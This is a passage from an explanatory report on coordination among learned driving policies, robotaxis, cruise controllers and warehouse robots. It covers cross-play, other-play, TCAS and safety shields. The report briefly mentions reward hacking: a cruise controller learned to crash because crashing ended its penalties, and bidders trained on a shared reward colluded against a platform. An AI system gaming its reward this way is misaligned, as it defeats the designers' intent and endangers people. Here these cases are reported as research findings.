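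Meetings between rival robotaxis will probably increase faster than the fleets, because the number of possible pairs is the product of the two fleets' sizes. If two companies in a city both double their fleets, the number of pairs quadruples. In August 2026, Tesla had 42 robotaxis in Texas and Waymo had 577, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*. By late October, more than 1,000 vehicles were registered to Tesla's Texas service, Alvarez reports. The two Tesla counts may not be comparable, but if they are, there were about 24 times as many possible pairs, even if Waymo added no cars. Phil Koopman, a safety expert quoted by The Next Web, says companies can no longer ignore rare events once they have about a hundred cars.

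### A give-way game

Suppose two cars meet at a gap wide enough for only one. One is heading uphill and the other downhill, and each chooses at the same moment to go or to wait. Both get a reward of 1 if exactly one goes, and 0 otherwise.

Two conventions work every time. Either the uphill car always goes first, or the downhill car always does. Cars that train together normally settle on one of these, and which one is a matter of chance. If the downhill car happens to wait slightly more than half the time early in training, the uphill car does better by going. That makes waiting an even better choice for the downhill car, and the small initial difference grows into a fixed rule.

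Now suppose four companies each train their own pair. A, B and C happen to learn "uphill first", and D learns "downhill first". The table shows what happens when an uphill car from one company meets a downhill car from another, with learning turned off.

| | Downhill car from A | Downhill car from B | Downhill car from C | Downhill car from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uphill car from A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Both go |
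| Uphill car from B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Both go |
| Uphill car from C | Pass | Pass | Pass | Both go |
| Uphill car from D | Both wait | Both wait | Both wait | Pass |

This is a cross-play matrix. The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows the test each company can run alone, and all four get a perfect score. Only six of the other twelve meetings succeed, so the average cross-play score is 0.5. Many such experiments would also average 0.5, since two companies that each pick a convention by coin toss match half the time. The full matrix is more informative than the average because it shows that A, B and C coordinate with one another while D fails with all three. The re-matching test that broke up the simulated sellers' high prices works the same way, except that the failure to coordinate there was good for customers.

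Real cars can try again after a failed attempt. If both chose at random between going and waiting, they would succeed half the time in each round, and the chance of still being stuck after five rounds would be 3%. Cars that follow fixed rules can do much worse. If each backs up when the other advances and advances when the other backs up, they could repeat the same moves forever. The Cybercab's movements in October look a little like this, but the match is poor because the Waymo reportedly kept edging forward throughout.

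### Other-play

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to train agents to coordinate with partners they have never met. "Zero-shot" means that the agents have not practised together. The researchers give self-driving cars from several firms as an example.

Their method looks for symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a game that change nothing important about it. In the give-way game, "go" and "wait" can swap places because the reward depends only on whether the two cars choose differently. An agent that relies on such a label is relying on something its future partner may have settled the other way. Other-play therefore trains each agent with a partner whose labels have been randomly shuffled:

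π* = argmax E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the total reward that the pair can expect, π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies, and φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the game's symmetries. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), without the shuffling.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. A match scores 1 on any of nine levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so they score 1 with their training partner but match a stranger only about one time in nine. Other-play agents pick the tenth lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest, and they score 0.9 with any other agent trained the same way.

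In the give-way game, other-play pairs "uphill first" with "downhill first" half the time, so "uphill first" scores only 0.5. If both cars could also squeeze towards the kerb and pass slowly for a reward of 0.8, other-play would choose that option. Self-play would not, because either convention earns 1. Without such an option, other-play cannot do better than random choice, because nothing in the game distinguishes the two conventions.

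The main experiment used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, varying the random starting point and the design of the neural network, and ran 10,000 games with every pairing.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with the other agents |
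|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents had invented private codes. In one pairing, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Card prediction is an extra task in which the agent learns to predict whether a card can be played. On its own, it helped slightly more than other-play, probably because it ties the agents' decisions to facts about the game instead of codes.

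The researchers also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, with only 20 games per agent, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

A designer has to tell the other-play algorithm what the symmetries are. That is easy for the colours in a card game, but a street has few exact symmetries and many near ones. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, also found that other-play can have several best solutions that are incompatible with each other, and that it has no consistent way of choosing between them. They fixed this with a tie-breaking rule, but they point out that the method was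 supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

Companies would also write their own versions of any shared training method. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters by varying the technical details of other-play, such as the network type and the learning rate schedule. Eleven of the 22 versions learned a cooperative game called Yokai well enough to compare. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another, so the details made little difference. This is encouraging for a common training standard, but the test covered only one game. Every agent also used other-play, so the results do not show what happens when one company uses it and a competitor uses something else.

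### Training with varied partners

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners so that it can't succeed by relying on a single private convention. This works only if the agent can find out what kind of partner it has. In the give-way game, an agent that trains with "uphill first" partners half the time and "downhill first" partners the other half still scores 0.5, because it has to move before it has seen what the other car does. If it had a second or two to see whether the other car slows down, it could learn to adapt to either kind of partner.

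Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents in Hanabi, but this did not produce good cross-play. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also write that training with varied partners often fails to prepare agents for new ones. They instead block off some of the game's states during training, so that the agent meets partners that behave in many imperfect ways. They report better results with unfamiliar partners, including people.

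Human drivers in a narrow street often use a glance or a wave to settle who goes first. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds a similar cue to other-play, a method for training agents to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. One agent may have learned to always pick the green object and another the purple one, and neither can tell which rule its partner follows. If each can see what the other is attending to, they can converge on the same object. Robotaxis would need an equivalent signal that other makers' cars can interpret, such as lights or a recognisable way of slowing down.

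The newest variant uses no conventional training. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), language-model agents separately write programs to play the games Hanabi and Yokai. The agents are told to avoid private conventions, and the main score comes from pairing each program with programs from other runs. A car company could similarly ask its developers to write software that works well with other companies' cars, but to measure the result it would need access to those cars or good imitations of them.

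### 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play

The largest published self-play driving experiment is Gigaflow, described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). Its simulator ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles. A single neural network controlled every car, truck, bicycle and pedestrian. The simulation covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-processor machine, without any data from human drivers.

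Agents were rewarded for reaching their destinations and staying in lane, and penalized for collisions, running red lights and harsh braking. The researchers varied the reward weights across agents, so some drove cautiously and a few would drive against traffic. Agents could not see each other's reward weights. Gigaflow therefore also trains agents with varied partners, though they all share one network.

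After training, the researchers set every agent's weights to favour safety and let the cars drive among themselves. The cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison favours the software because every other car on the road was a copy with the same cautious settings. The 3 million km figure is therefore a self-play result, on the diagonal of the cross-play matrix.

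Gigaflow beat the best earlier system on three public benchmarks, all with traffic it had not trained with. In nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 short scenes based on real driving logs. In Waymax, which also uses recorded scenes, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The other cars in both follow versions of a simple formula for keeping a safe distance. The researchers reviewed the Waymax collisions and judged that only five were avoidable and Gigaflow's fault. Most of the rest were due to the other cars' behaviour, such as swerving into Gigaflow's car, or to scenes that began with vehicles overlapping.

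On the third benchmark, CARLA, a third of all recorded faults were gridlocks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute these to the benchmark's own traffic and count them as a limitation of the test. That may be fair for ranking driving systems, but a city needs to look for gridlocks with unfamiliar software, because they block the street whichever program is at fault.

### When copies are too cooperative

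Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar but much smaller networks on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the networks in a real car. Their cars became blocked in 17% of the CARLA scenarios. One of the two causes was a standoff in which the car pulled out to pass a vehicle ahead while another was coming towards it, both braked in time, and then neither did anything to clear the way.

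They also simulated 63 meetings at junctions between a car on the main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. Both cars used the same trained policy, and there were no collisions. But the car with the right of way let the other go first in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the line from the cars, only one outcome changed. The policy had evidently learned its own way of settling who goes first, with little or no use of the traffic rule.

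This is harmless when both cars run the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait and might not brake. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles. Some of their training data also suggest that one careful driver can do little alone to prevent a crash. As in Gigaflow, each car had a randomly chosen penalty for collisions. In 49% of crashes between vehicles, at least one car had a penalty in the lowest tenth of the range, compared with about 19% expected for random pairs. The size of the other car's penalty made little difference.

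The Tartu networks had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and far less driving experience, so larger networks might avoid some of these faults. But more self-play alone would not necessarily teach them to obey the give-way line, because ignoring it did not lower the copies' reward.

### How two aircraft choose opposite manoeuvres

Airliners rely on a collision avoidance system called TCAS for this choice, rather than on learning. TCAS tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The two aircraft need opposite instructions, because they may still collide if both climb.

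About once a second, each aircraft's TCAS queries the other's transponder and estimates the time until the two are closest. With 6 nautical miles between them and a closing speed of 720 knots, for example, they have 30 seconds. When the time falls below a threshold, TCAS treats the other aircraft as a threat and chooses a direction as follows:

1. It checks whether the other aircraft has already sent a message announcing its choice.
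2. If so, it chooses the opposite direction. If not, it picks the direction that it expects to give the most separation.
3. It sends its own choice to the other aircraft and keeps repeating the message.
4. If both have chosen the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

The address is a unique number assigned to each aircraft, and it has no bearing on which one should climb. It works as a tie-breaker because both computers can compare the same two numbers and must reach the same answer. In the give-way game, a rule of this kind would make every cell of the matrix a success.

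A convention can still fail if one side departs from it. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS instructed a cargo jet to descend and a passenger jet to climb, but the passenger jet's crew followed an air traffic controller's earlier instruction to descend. The aircraft collided and 71 people died. International rules now make clear that pilots must follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller. A later version of the software also checks whether the other aircraft is following its instruction and can reverse both instructions if it is not.

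### A common rule for robotaxi makers

Traffic law already has some conventions for narrow streets. California's vehicle code, for example, requires a driver going downhill to give way to one coming uphill where there is no room to pass, and to reverse if necessary. But this rule doesn't apply on level streets, and on a slope it works only if both cars judge the width and the gradient the same way.

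Rules based on each car's own measurements can fail when the distances are nearly equal. If the car nearer to a passing place has to reverse, each car might estimate that the other is nearer by a metre, and both would wait. Robotaxi makers would therefore need a shared message format or a visible signal, as well as a common definition of when two cars are stuck. For example, two cars that have faced each other for ten seconds without progress could each broadcast a number, and the car with the higher number would give way. Drawing a new random number for each meeting would prevent a company from giving its fleet permanent priority.

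Giving each car a single number also works for three cars, because the numbers always put them in order. Separate rules for each pair could leave all three stuck, with the Waymo waiting for the Zoox, the Zoox for the Cybercab and the Cybercab for the Waymo.

Coordination is harder on streets than in the air when cars have no room to move. TCAS has two basic options, climb or descend, and aircraft normally have room for either. A robotaxi may be unable to reverse, like the Cybercab that had a second Waymo behind it in November. The messages would have to include which moves each car can make, and the car behind may have to move first.

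The rule would also need to specify whether a car follows it or the company's remote staff when the two conflict. Remote staff can advise or redirect a stuck car, but like the controller in the Überlingen collision, they may not know what the other car is about to do. If they send their car forward when the rule requires it to back up, the standoff could get worse. The rule would also need an exception for when a person is driving the other car, because that driver has no number to send. The robotaxi would then have to fall back on ordinary driving.

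Finally, somebody would have to test the cars together. Five companies form ten pairs, and an update by one company affects four of those pairs. There are far fewer pairs than full joint policies on a street, and most of the tests could be simulated if each company provided a copy of its software that competitors could run but not inspect. These tests would still be needed if the cars were proven not to collide, as a later section discusses for mobile robots and drones, because cars can avoid collisions while blocking each other forever.

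### The case for learned conventions

A written rule covers only the situations its writers foresaw. In Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' simulations, agents learned, without rules or messages, to merge from several highway lanes into one when the others were blocked, and to combine three streams of traffic where there were no lights. Specifying every such case in advance would be difficult. A learned policy can also use another car's movement as information. A car that slows down in a narrow street, for example, gives some indication of who should go first, and the Gigaflow policy changed its manoeuvre when a nearby car stopped or cut in unexpectedly.

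Developers can also repeat the training for each new place. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) presents NOMAD, a method that adapts a driving policy to a new city by running self-play on that city's map, without recordings of people driving there. Separately trained driving policies may clash less often than agents in the lever game, because lanes and directions of travel can push separate training runs towards the same solution, though this helps less on a narrow street with room for only one car.

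The strongest argument for learning is that human drivers already share a convention. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a small amount of human driving data to steer self-play towards that convention. They warn that agents rewarded only for reaching the destination safely can learn "alien" habits such as driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

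They first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They then ran self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years, with a penalty whenever the new policy's choices differed from the imitator's:

loss = self-play loss + λ · D(imitator ‖ policy),

where D measures the difference between the two sets of action probabilities and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a test among replayed human drivers, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% of scenes to 0.7%. Using 30 hours of data brought no further improvement on that measure. The share of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, so the benefit had a cost.

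If every company tied its cars to the same human habits, the cars might also coordinate better with one another, without any company sharing its software. The replay test cannot show whether they would, because a recorded driver follows the same path whatever the robotaxi does. The two can collide, but they can never end up waiting for each other. Human habits also vary between places, and an empty car cannot do some of what human drivers do in a tight spot, such as waving the other car through.

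Robotaxis could combine learning with a fixed rule, using learned driving in ordinary traffic and the shared tie-breaker only once they are stuck. ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, also combines the two. It gets its advice from a table that a computer optimised in advance over a vast number of simulated encounters, but it still exchanges messages so that the two aircraft choose opposite directions.

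## One hundred learned cruise controllers on a highway

Cars can also disrupt traffic even when none of them gets stuck or breaks a rule. On a busy highway, drivers who each keep a safe distance can together produce stop-and-go waves, in which traffic slows to a crawl and speeds up again for no visible reason. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tried to damp these waves by putting about 100 cars with modified cruise control on a highway near Nashville, Tennessee. Most of the cars ran a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

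### How small speed changes grow

Suppose a car slows from 60 to 55 mph. The driver behind reacts a moment later, when the gap has already shrunk, and has to slow to a little below 55 to reopen it. The next driver faces a slightly larger drop in speed and slows even more. Traffic far enough back can come to a standstill even though nobody has followed too closely.

A line of cars is string stable if a change in the lead car's speed shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it grows. If each follower multiplies the change by g, the nth follower's change is gⁿ times the original. With g = 1.05, the twentieth follower's change is about 2.7 times the original, so a 5 mph drop grows to more than 13 mph. With g = 0.95, the same drop shrinks to less than 2 mph. The difference is hard to see in how any one car responds to the car ahead, since the first follower slows by 5.25 mph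 in one case and 4.75 mph in the other.

One car that damps changes in speed can make up for many that amplify them. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017), 21 people and one automated car drove round a circular track, where human drivers reliably produce stop-and-go waves. Switching on a hand-designed controller in the automated car reduced the variance of speeds by 50% to 80% and fuel use by 20% to 40%. The circular track favours the controller because every wave returns to the automated car and nobody can change lanes.

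### Tests of commercial cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver sets and slows down to keep its distance from the car ahead. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested it on seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. These systems were not known to involve learning, and their code was secret, so the researchers had each car follow a lead car through set speed changes and fitted a formula to its response:

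acceleration = k₁(s − η − hv) + k₂(v_lead − v).

Here s is the gap, η is the gap at a standstill, v and v_lead are the two cars' speeds, and h is the target time gap. k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the system corrects errors in distance and speed. The fitted version also includes a sensor delay of up to a second.

Without the delay, a car that follows this formula damps every small speed change only if k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2. Gunter and colleagues fitted the formula to seven car models at their shortest and longest gap settings, and the left side is below 0.9 in all 14 cases. The delay makes stability harder to achieve, and all seven models were string unstable at both settings. Longer gaps help, but they take up road space. One of the sedans kept a gap of about 0.8 seconds at its shortest setting and would have needed about 2.5 seconds to meet the condition, even with no delay.

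The researchers then drove seven of these sedans in a line behind a lead car, which slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one in front. The last one fell below 25 mph, the minimum for its cruise control, and its driver had to take over. The initial drop of 6 mph had grown to 25 mph, an increase of about 23% per car. The fitted formula had predicted a drop of only 21 mph.

String instability is easier to test for than the failures in the robotaxi case. The followers' effects multiply, so a careful test of one car following another can predict how a long line will behave. But an unstable system is not necessarily worse than a human driver, and Gunter and colleagues did not compare the two. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), an earlier test of a luxury electric car, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues calculated that even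 an unstable system could damp some disturbances in lines of moderate length.

### A simulator built from recorded drives

CIRCLES aimed to make highway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of its learned controller.

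Jang and colleagues based their simulator on recordings from an instrumented car that people had driven along 14.5 km of Interstate 24, because a detailed simulation of the highway would have been slow to run and hard to calibrate. The first car in a single lane replays one of these recordings. The learning car follows it, and behind that are 24 cars that imitate human drivers and are set to be string unstable. The learning car therefore makes up 4% of the cars behind the leader. The researchers kept some recordings for evaluation and added a model of lane changes to test whether the controllers could cope with cars cutting in.

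### Rewarding fuel savings in the cars behind

The first version of the reward penalised the learning car's own fuel use and hard acceleration. In simulation, the controller opened huge gaps to save fuel and crashed because a crash ended the penalties. A second version added a penalty for gaps that were too short or too long. The crashes continued, and even the controllers that reduced their own car's fuel use did not reduce the fuel use of the traffic as a whole.

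The third version counted the fuel used by the 24 cars behind as well, and also made the controller plan further ahead. The crashes stopped, and fuel economy across the whole group improved by 20%. After two more revisions, the reward was

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − (c₃/n) Σ Eᵢ − c₄P,

where a is the car's acceleration, Eᵢ is the fuel that car i is using, and the sum covers the controlled car and those behind it. P is 1 if the gap is outside the allowed range and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ set the weight of each part. Without a limit on the gap, the best way to save fuel would be to stop. A shared reward taught Alibaba's bidders to collude against the platform, but here it was necessary, because most of the benefit of smooth driving goes to the people behind.

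A central program called the Speed Planner combined live traffic data with reports from the controlled cars and sent each car a target speed, v_target, over the mobile network (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*). This let a car slow down for a jam it could not yet detect, although the traffic data were about three minutes old.

### Copying one learner to many cars

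Only one car in the simulator was learning, and the rest followed fixed rules, so its environment did not shift as it does when several agents learn independently. Jang and colleagues could therefore train the car's policy with proximal policy optimisation, an ordinary single-agent method, and then copy it to the whole fleet.

This shortcut is reasonable when controlled cars are rare. In a single lane, a car mainly affects the cars behind it. With 24 human drivers in between, the next controlled car meets what looks like normal traffic, but somewhat smoother. The copies need no convention because they have no right of way to settle, and they did not communicate directly.

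Jang and colleagues simulated a line of 200 vehicles to test how ten cars running an earlier version of the controller behaved together. Each controlled car's speed varied less than that of the one before it, and fuel economy across all 200 vehicles improved by 12.7%.

Many cars can also be trained together. In an earlier simulation of a multi-lane California freeway, multi-agent training reduced fuel use by 25% with 10% of the cars controlled. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a variable speed limit system on Interstate 24 itself whose controllers came from multi-agent training.

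### Limits on what the controller could do

The deployed network set the maximum speed and the following gap (roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds) on the car's own cruise control. The manufacturer's system still operated the accelerator and brakes and kept the distance. This gave the network less influence over the car, but allowed it to run on nearly 100 cars instead of a few. The network needed only a signal for whether there was a car within about 80 metres ahead, not the exact distance to it.

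A further layer kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, with an absolute minimum of 20 mph and maximum of 73 mph. Jang and colleagues added this limit after test drivers commented on the ride. They also trained a separate network for speeds above 60 mph, because the low-speed network had slowed free-flowing traffic by more than a quarter in simulation.

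These limits are a simple safety filter, which the next section covers. They protect the people in and around one car but do not guarantee smooth traffic. A filter that often brakes late and hard could itself start a traffic wave.

### From the simulator to 100 cars

The team had already tried learned controllers on four cars on the same highway. For the larger test, it converted the trained network to run on a small computer in each car and checked that the converted version gave the same outputs as the original. The team then found more bugs during test drives with a laptop connected. The consortium also simulated the routes before sending out the fleet (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024, *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test*).

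During the test week, changes usually went to a few cars before the main fleet. Every car had a trained driver, and the controller was meant to operate only westbound, the direction of the morning congestion.

| Day | Main fleet | Trial cars | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Over 80 cars on standard cruise control | 5 | Slow response to commands; Speed Planner failures; speed setting jumped to 59 mph when the car stopped |
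| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | 8 | None listed |
| Wednesday | Over 80 cars with the learned controller | 10 | Some eastbound locations mistaken for westbound; server down for about 10 minutes |
| Thursday | Over 80 cars with the learned controller | 10 | Server slow or not responding |
| Friday | 100 cars with the learned controller | None | None listed |

Most of these faults were in the systems around the learned policy. The server problems are the most relevant to joint behaviour, because all the cars depended on the same server and could lose their target speeds at the same moment. Thursday's slowdown came from a database query that needed more and more computation, and storing its results made the query over 100 times faster by Friday.

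Jang and colleagues report that 100 Nissans ran the learned controller on the last day. Other accounts describe a fleet of 100 in which some cars ran other controllers. For example, *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a hand-designed controller on one of the cars dissipated a wave in open traffic.

### What the cameras measured

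Along 4.2 miles of the highway, 276 cameras recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. Jang and colleagues could not observe the same traffic without the controlled cars, and traffic varied too much from day to day for a simple comparison between days. They therefore compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest controlled car, using data from 7 to 9 am on Wednesday to Friday.

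Vehicles close behind a controlled car had less variable speeds and a lower estimated rate of fuel use than those further back. The researchers also plotted speed against acceleration for slower traffic on Friday between 7 and 8 am. By their figures, the points for vehicles within 300 metres of a controlled car covered an area about 16% smaller than the points for those 300 to 600 metres behind one.

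Successful smoothing would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. Average speeds were also lower close behind the controlled cars, and an engine tends to burn less fuel per second at lower speeds, even if it uses no less per mile. Dense traffic packs the controlled cars closer together, so vehicles in slow traffic are more likely to be near one. Some of the difference could therefore have existed without any control. The fuel figures are also estimates, calculated from each vehicle's type and movement and the slope of the road.

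The researchers also compared Friday with Tuesday, when the main fleet stayed off the road. Speeds clustered around 22 and 67 mph on Tuesday and were more evenly spread on Friday, but Tuesday's bad weather may have affected the traffic. Jang and colleagues say their findings are preliminary and suggest a smoothing effect. Vanderbilt University's project page, *CIRCLES*, however, states that the experiment demonstrated smoothing with about 5% of the traffic under control. The share was probably lower for much of the time. Hayat and colleagues expected 1% to 3%.

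### Simulated savings and newer studies

The large energy savings are simulation results. The table shows the deployed controller's results at a share of 4%, calculated from the figures Jang and colleagues published for two versions of the Speed Planner.

| Simulated traffic | Fuel per mile | Vehicles per hour | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | −3% | +15% | +9% |
| Stop-and-go wave | −17% to −23% | +2% to +3% | −2% |
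| Free flow | No change | +2% | No change |

As expected, the controller saved the most fuel when there was a traffic wave to remove. In another congested scenario, it improved fuel economy by 9.1%. These simulations used a single lane and simplified models of human drivers, so they are not evidence that the fleet saved this much fuel in Nashville.

Newer work has improved the tools but has not settled that question. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* checks the project's fuel models against real vehicles and notes how heavily its energy results rely on them. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of camera data from 2024 to generate more than 500,000 virtual trips through real waves. It estimates how far smoothing could reduce emissions, but does not test controlled cars. A stronger field test would turn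 the controllers on for some mornings and off for others, chosen at random, over enough weeks to average out changes in weather and traffic demand.

### At a higher share

The Nashville test showed that about 100 copies of a learned policy can operate in real traffic with drivers ready to take over. It also provided suggestive evidence that the cars running the policy smoothed the flow of traffic behind them, but it provides little evidence about a highway where most cars run such software.

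More controlled cars would make each one's task easier. If human drivers each amplify a speed change by 5%, a line of 24 drivers makes the change about 3.2 times as large, and the one controlled car has to cut it to less than a third to compensate. If one car in ten is controlled, it only has to cut the change to about two-thirds. The controller for the California freeway was trained with 10% of cars controlled, and in simulation it continued to save fuel when that share changed.

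The controllers smooth traffic partly by leaving larger gaps, which could reduce the road's capacity. At 25 metres per second, with 7 metres for each car and its standstill gap, a lane with time gaps of 1.24 seconds carries about 2,370 cars an hour. This falls by only 2% if 4% of the cars keep a gap of 2 seconds, but by a third, to about 1,580, if all of them do. The loss might be smaller in practice, because the controlled cars in the 200-vehicle simulation left smaller gaps as the waves weakened. Human drivers may also move into the gaps, which can cause new braking, although Stern and colleagues note that the space these drivers leave behind can damp waves in their old lane.

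If controlled cars made up a large share of traffic, they would often follow each other, as in self-play driving, but the deployed policy was trained in a simulator with no other controlled cars. Several controlled cars could also end up side by side at the same low speed and block the highway.

When few cars are controlled, the Speed Planner's data mostly describe human traffic. If most cars followed its targets, the data would largely reflect the targets it had sent three minutes earlier, and correcting for them could create new oscillations. A server failure would also change the speed of most cars at once.

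## Mobile robots and drones with safety filters

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided in a grocery warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. About 800 staff left the building, and around 100 firefighters needed more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). Nobody was hurt. The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid the robots drive on, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021).

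A central system directed these robots' movements. According to *Hives of activity*, an Ingenia article from the year before the fire, the system contacted each robot ten times a second and cleared it to enter a particular square. Ocado's technology chief said the robots could never have worked fast enough if they had to avoid one another on their own. The article calls the system "machine learning-based" but does not mention reinforcement learning, and Ocado's statement does not explain why the robots collided. The fire is therefore not evidence about learned policies, but it does show how much damage a collision between a few small robots can cause.

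When robots choose their own moves, developers have three main ways to keep them from colliding. Constrained training teaches the policies to keep collisions rare. Shields and control barrier functions are safety filters, which replace a policy's unsafe actions before they reach the motors. The speed limits on the highway cruise controllers each acted on a single car, but when two robots approach each other, the safety of one robot's action depends on what the other does.

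### Limits on expected cost

In constrained training, each agent receives a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for every collision. The agents then maximise their reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit d:

E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where cₜ is the cost at step t and γ is the discount factor. MACPO, short for multi-agent constrained policy optimisation, updates the agents' policies one after another. Each update may change a policy only slightly and has to keep the estimated cost within the limit.

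A simpler variant, MAPPO-Lagrangian, subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where C is the measured cost and η is a small step size. If the agents collide too often, λ rises and collisions become more expensive. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls again.

The limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still cause collisions. If the limit is one collision per thousand trips, a warehouse whose robots make 100,000 trips a day could have 100 collisions a day and still meet it. Discounting can also hide late collisions. If γ is 0.99, a collision at step 300 adds only about 0.05 to the total. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this kind of limit with one that has to hold at every moment of every run, which a robot needs if it must never hit anything.

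Setting d to zero does not solve the problem. The agents still learn about collisions by colliding, and λ can then never fall, because the measured cost is never negative. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that Lagrangian methods can be unstable, slow to converge and sensitive to their settings. Constrained training is better suited to costs that matter on average, such as energy use or wear.

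### Shields

A shield starts from a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "A and B are never in the same cell". Software combines the rule with a model of every state the system can be in and works out which states are safe:

1. It discards every state that already breaks the rule.
2. It discards every remaining state from which no joint action is certain to lead to another remaining state.
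3. It repeats step 2 until nothing changes.

The shield then blocks every action that could lead to a discarded state. For example, a robot that needs two cells to stop is already in a discarded state when it drives at full speed toward a wall one cell away. As long as the model is right, the guarantee holds whatever the policies do, so developers can retrain them without checking again for collisions.

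ElSayed-Aly and colleagues applied shields to groups of learning agents in 2021. They used either one central shield for all the agents or several "factored" shields, each responsible for some of them (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*). A central shield requires every agent's intended action before any of them moves. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of agents. On a ten-by-ten grid, one robot has 100 possible positions, two have 10,000 combinations and five have 10 billion.

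Melcer and colleagues showed in 2022 how to split a central shield into local ones that need no communication, but the local shields can rule out useful actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the problem with two agents that each have two actions. Suppose robots A and B stand on either side of an empty cell, and each can enter or wait. Of the four combinations, only both entering is unsafe.

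A central shield allows the other three combinations of actions. If each robot's shield has to be safe whatever the other robot does, neither robot can ever enter. Melcer and colleagues' method is less strict. It starts from a safe combination, such as both waiting, and adds an action for one robot only if every resulting combination is still safe. It could therefore allow A to enter, but B would then have to wait, even when A was going somewhere else.

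### Contracts between robots

Adalat and colleagues let each local shield rely on promises from the other agents. In one of their simulations, two robots stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through to a goal. The safety rule requires that the runner always have a way back. If the other two could leave their plates at any time, the runner's shield would have to keep it out of the doorways. But if both promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, it can go through.

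A contract is a set of promises, one for each robot. Software accepts a contract only if the promises together imply the safety rule, every robot always has at least one permitted action, and any combination of permitted actions keeps all the promises. Robots A and B may rely on each other's promises. This circularity is harmless because the software checks the whole contract at once.

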